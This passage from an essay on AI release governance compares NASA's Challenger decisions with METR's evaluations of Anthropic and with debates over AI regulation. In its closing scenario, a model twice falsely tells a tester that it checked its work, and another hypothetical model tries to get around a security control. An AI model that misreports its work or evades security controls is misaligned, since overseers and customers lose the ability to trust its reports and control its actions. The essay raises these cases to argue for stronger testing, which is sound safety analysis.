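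A company can reduce the first problem by asking each objector to describe the harm and name a test that would change their mind, but it shouldn't ask for a probability. Boisjoly could have done both without a number. People who fear their managers would still need an anonymous channel.

### METR inside Anthropic

NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle program for money and analysis. Anthropic's arrangements with METR are a recent test of whether an AI company can give its evaluators more independence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

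METR published several reviews of Anthropic that autumn, on different terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the most ambitious.

| Published | What the evaluators had | What Anthropic could do to the text |
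|---|---|---|
| 1 September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days with the model | Edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| 20 October, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| 5 November, research speed | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information, which METR could disclose |

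In the November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

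The factor of two mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold for automated research at double the earlier rate. The public version of the August report put the gain from using AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

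In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

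Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left out the doubt that mattered most, and what remained favored the company. NASA's charts similarly lost their warnings as they moved up the levels of review. Unlike NASA, Anthropic let an outsider read the private version, so the public learned about the omission within three months.

This independence has limits:

- METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment.
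- Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, as Bot Mutiny reports.
- METR took no payment, but it needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.
- The verdict on the July models came in November, too late to influence how Anthropic used them over the summer.

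The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a technical authority that would grant or deny waivers itself. An evaluator that can publish its findings but cannot block a release also has less power than that authority would have had.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive wants a law to require some of these checks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements in November:

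- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in each company
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
- government control over the pace of the most advanced development

Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian countries would get ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

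Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, Axios reported. Sacks had already objected to Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, arguing that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026) in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. He preferred to discipline them through product liability instead of an approval system, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

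Sacks is right that companies can slow down by themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. His suspicion is also reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But a company that slows down alone does not slow its rivals. Liability is a weak substitute for checks before a release, because it deters only managers who think an accident is likely. Thiokol's managers approved Challenger's launch despite the penalty in the company's contract.

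### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA's designs did not allow for O-ring erosion or foam loss, so engineers could recognize each as a deviation. AI companies publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but they have no agreed design standard with measured margins. Models often do things their developers did not intend, and it is hard to tell which of these faults are early signs of something worse. A company's own thresholds are a partial substitute for such a standard, if the company doesn't revise them whenever a model gets close to them.

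Unlike a launch, many AI releases can also be reversed. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within three days. It is therefore reasonable to accept weaker evidence for a product that runs on the company's own computers, though withdrawing it still hurts people. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, businesses that had built products on it had to look for a replacement (Information Matters, 2026).

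Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is as final as a launch because anyone can keep a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards. A developer should need stronger evidence of safety to publish weights than to release a model it can switch off.

NASA also knew that the danger would begin at launch. An AI model can do harm before its release, while staff are testing it or using it to build its successor. Outsiders who watch only public releases miss this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, its progress had not sped up. So a company needs to decide whether a model is safe before using it widely in-house, and sometimes before continuing to train it.

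Most of the people at risk from a shuttle flight were astronauts who had volunteered, even if nobody had told them about the O-rings. People who never chose to use an AI model could suffer from a cyberattack or a weapon that it helped someone create. This difference strengthens the case for requiring proof of safety and for having someone other than the developer judge it.

AI companies face stronger competition than shuttle managers did. NASA set the Node 2 date and could have moved it. If an AI company waits, a rival may release something similar, so waiting removes only part of the danger, not all of it as the simple launch model assumes. If there is a 60 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous AI model, waiting removes only 40 percent of the risk. But every company can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody waits. Amodei (2026) calls this a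 "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

False alarms also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later, and he hopes AI will speed up such discoveries. Slowing the whole field for years could therefore lead to preventable deaths. But most objections at a release meeting would delay the release by only days, and a company should not use the harm of a long pause as a reason to skip a short test.

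### One concern under two defaults

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday. The model can carry out long office tasks by itself and has matched or beaten its predecessor on every automated test. At a meeting on Tuesday, a tester reports that the model twice told her it had checked its work when it had not. She did not count her sessions, so she cannot say how often this happens.

| | Release unless someone shows danger | Hold until someone answers the concern |
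|---|---|---|
| The chair asks | How often does it happen? | Which test shows that it is rare? |
| The answer | Nobody knows | None, because the tests used only short tasks |
| The company | Lists a known issue and releases on Thursday | Runs 600 long tasks and decides on Friday |
| Who measures the fault | Customers, by accident | The company |

The evidence at the meeting is the same in both columns. The extra test then provides a measured fault rate in place of the tester's impression. If none of the 600 tasks shows the fault, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the fault affects fewer than one task in 200. If 12 do, the rate is about 2 percent, and customers who run a million such tasks a day would receive around 20,000 false assurances.

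Most concerns of this kind may turn out to be harmless. If nine in ten are harmless and each delays a release by a day, the company loses nine days to false alarms for every real fault it catches. If the company can withdraw the model after release, it might reasonably compromise by releasing it on Thursday to a small group of customers who know about the problem, while the tests run.

That compromise would be wrong if the company were about to publish the weights, or if the tester had twice seen the model try to get around a security control. In either case the company should hold the release, and in the second it should also stop staff from using the model, even though the tester still can't quantify the risk.
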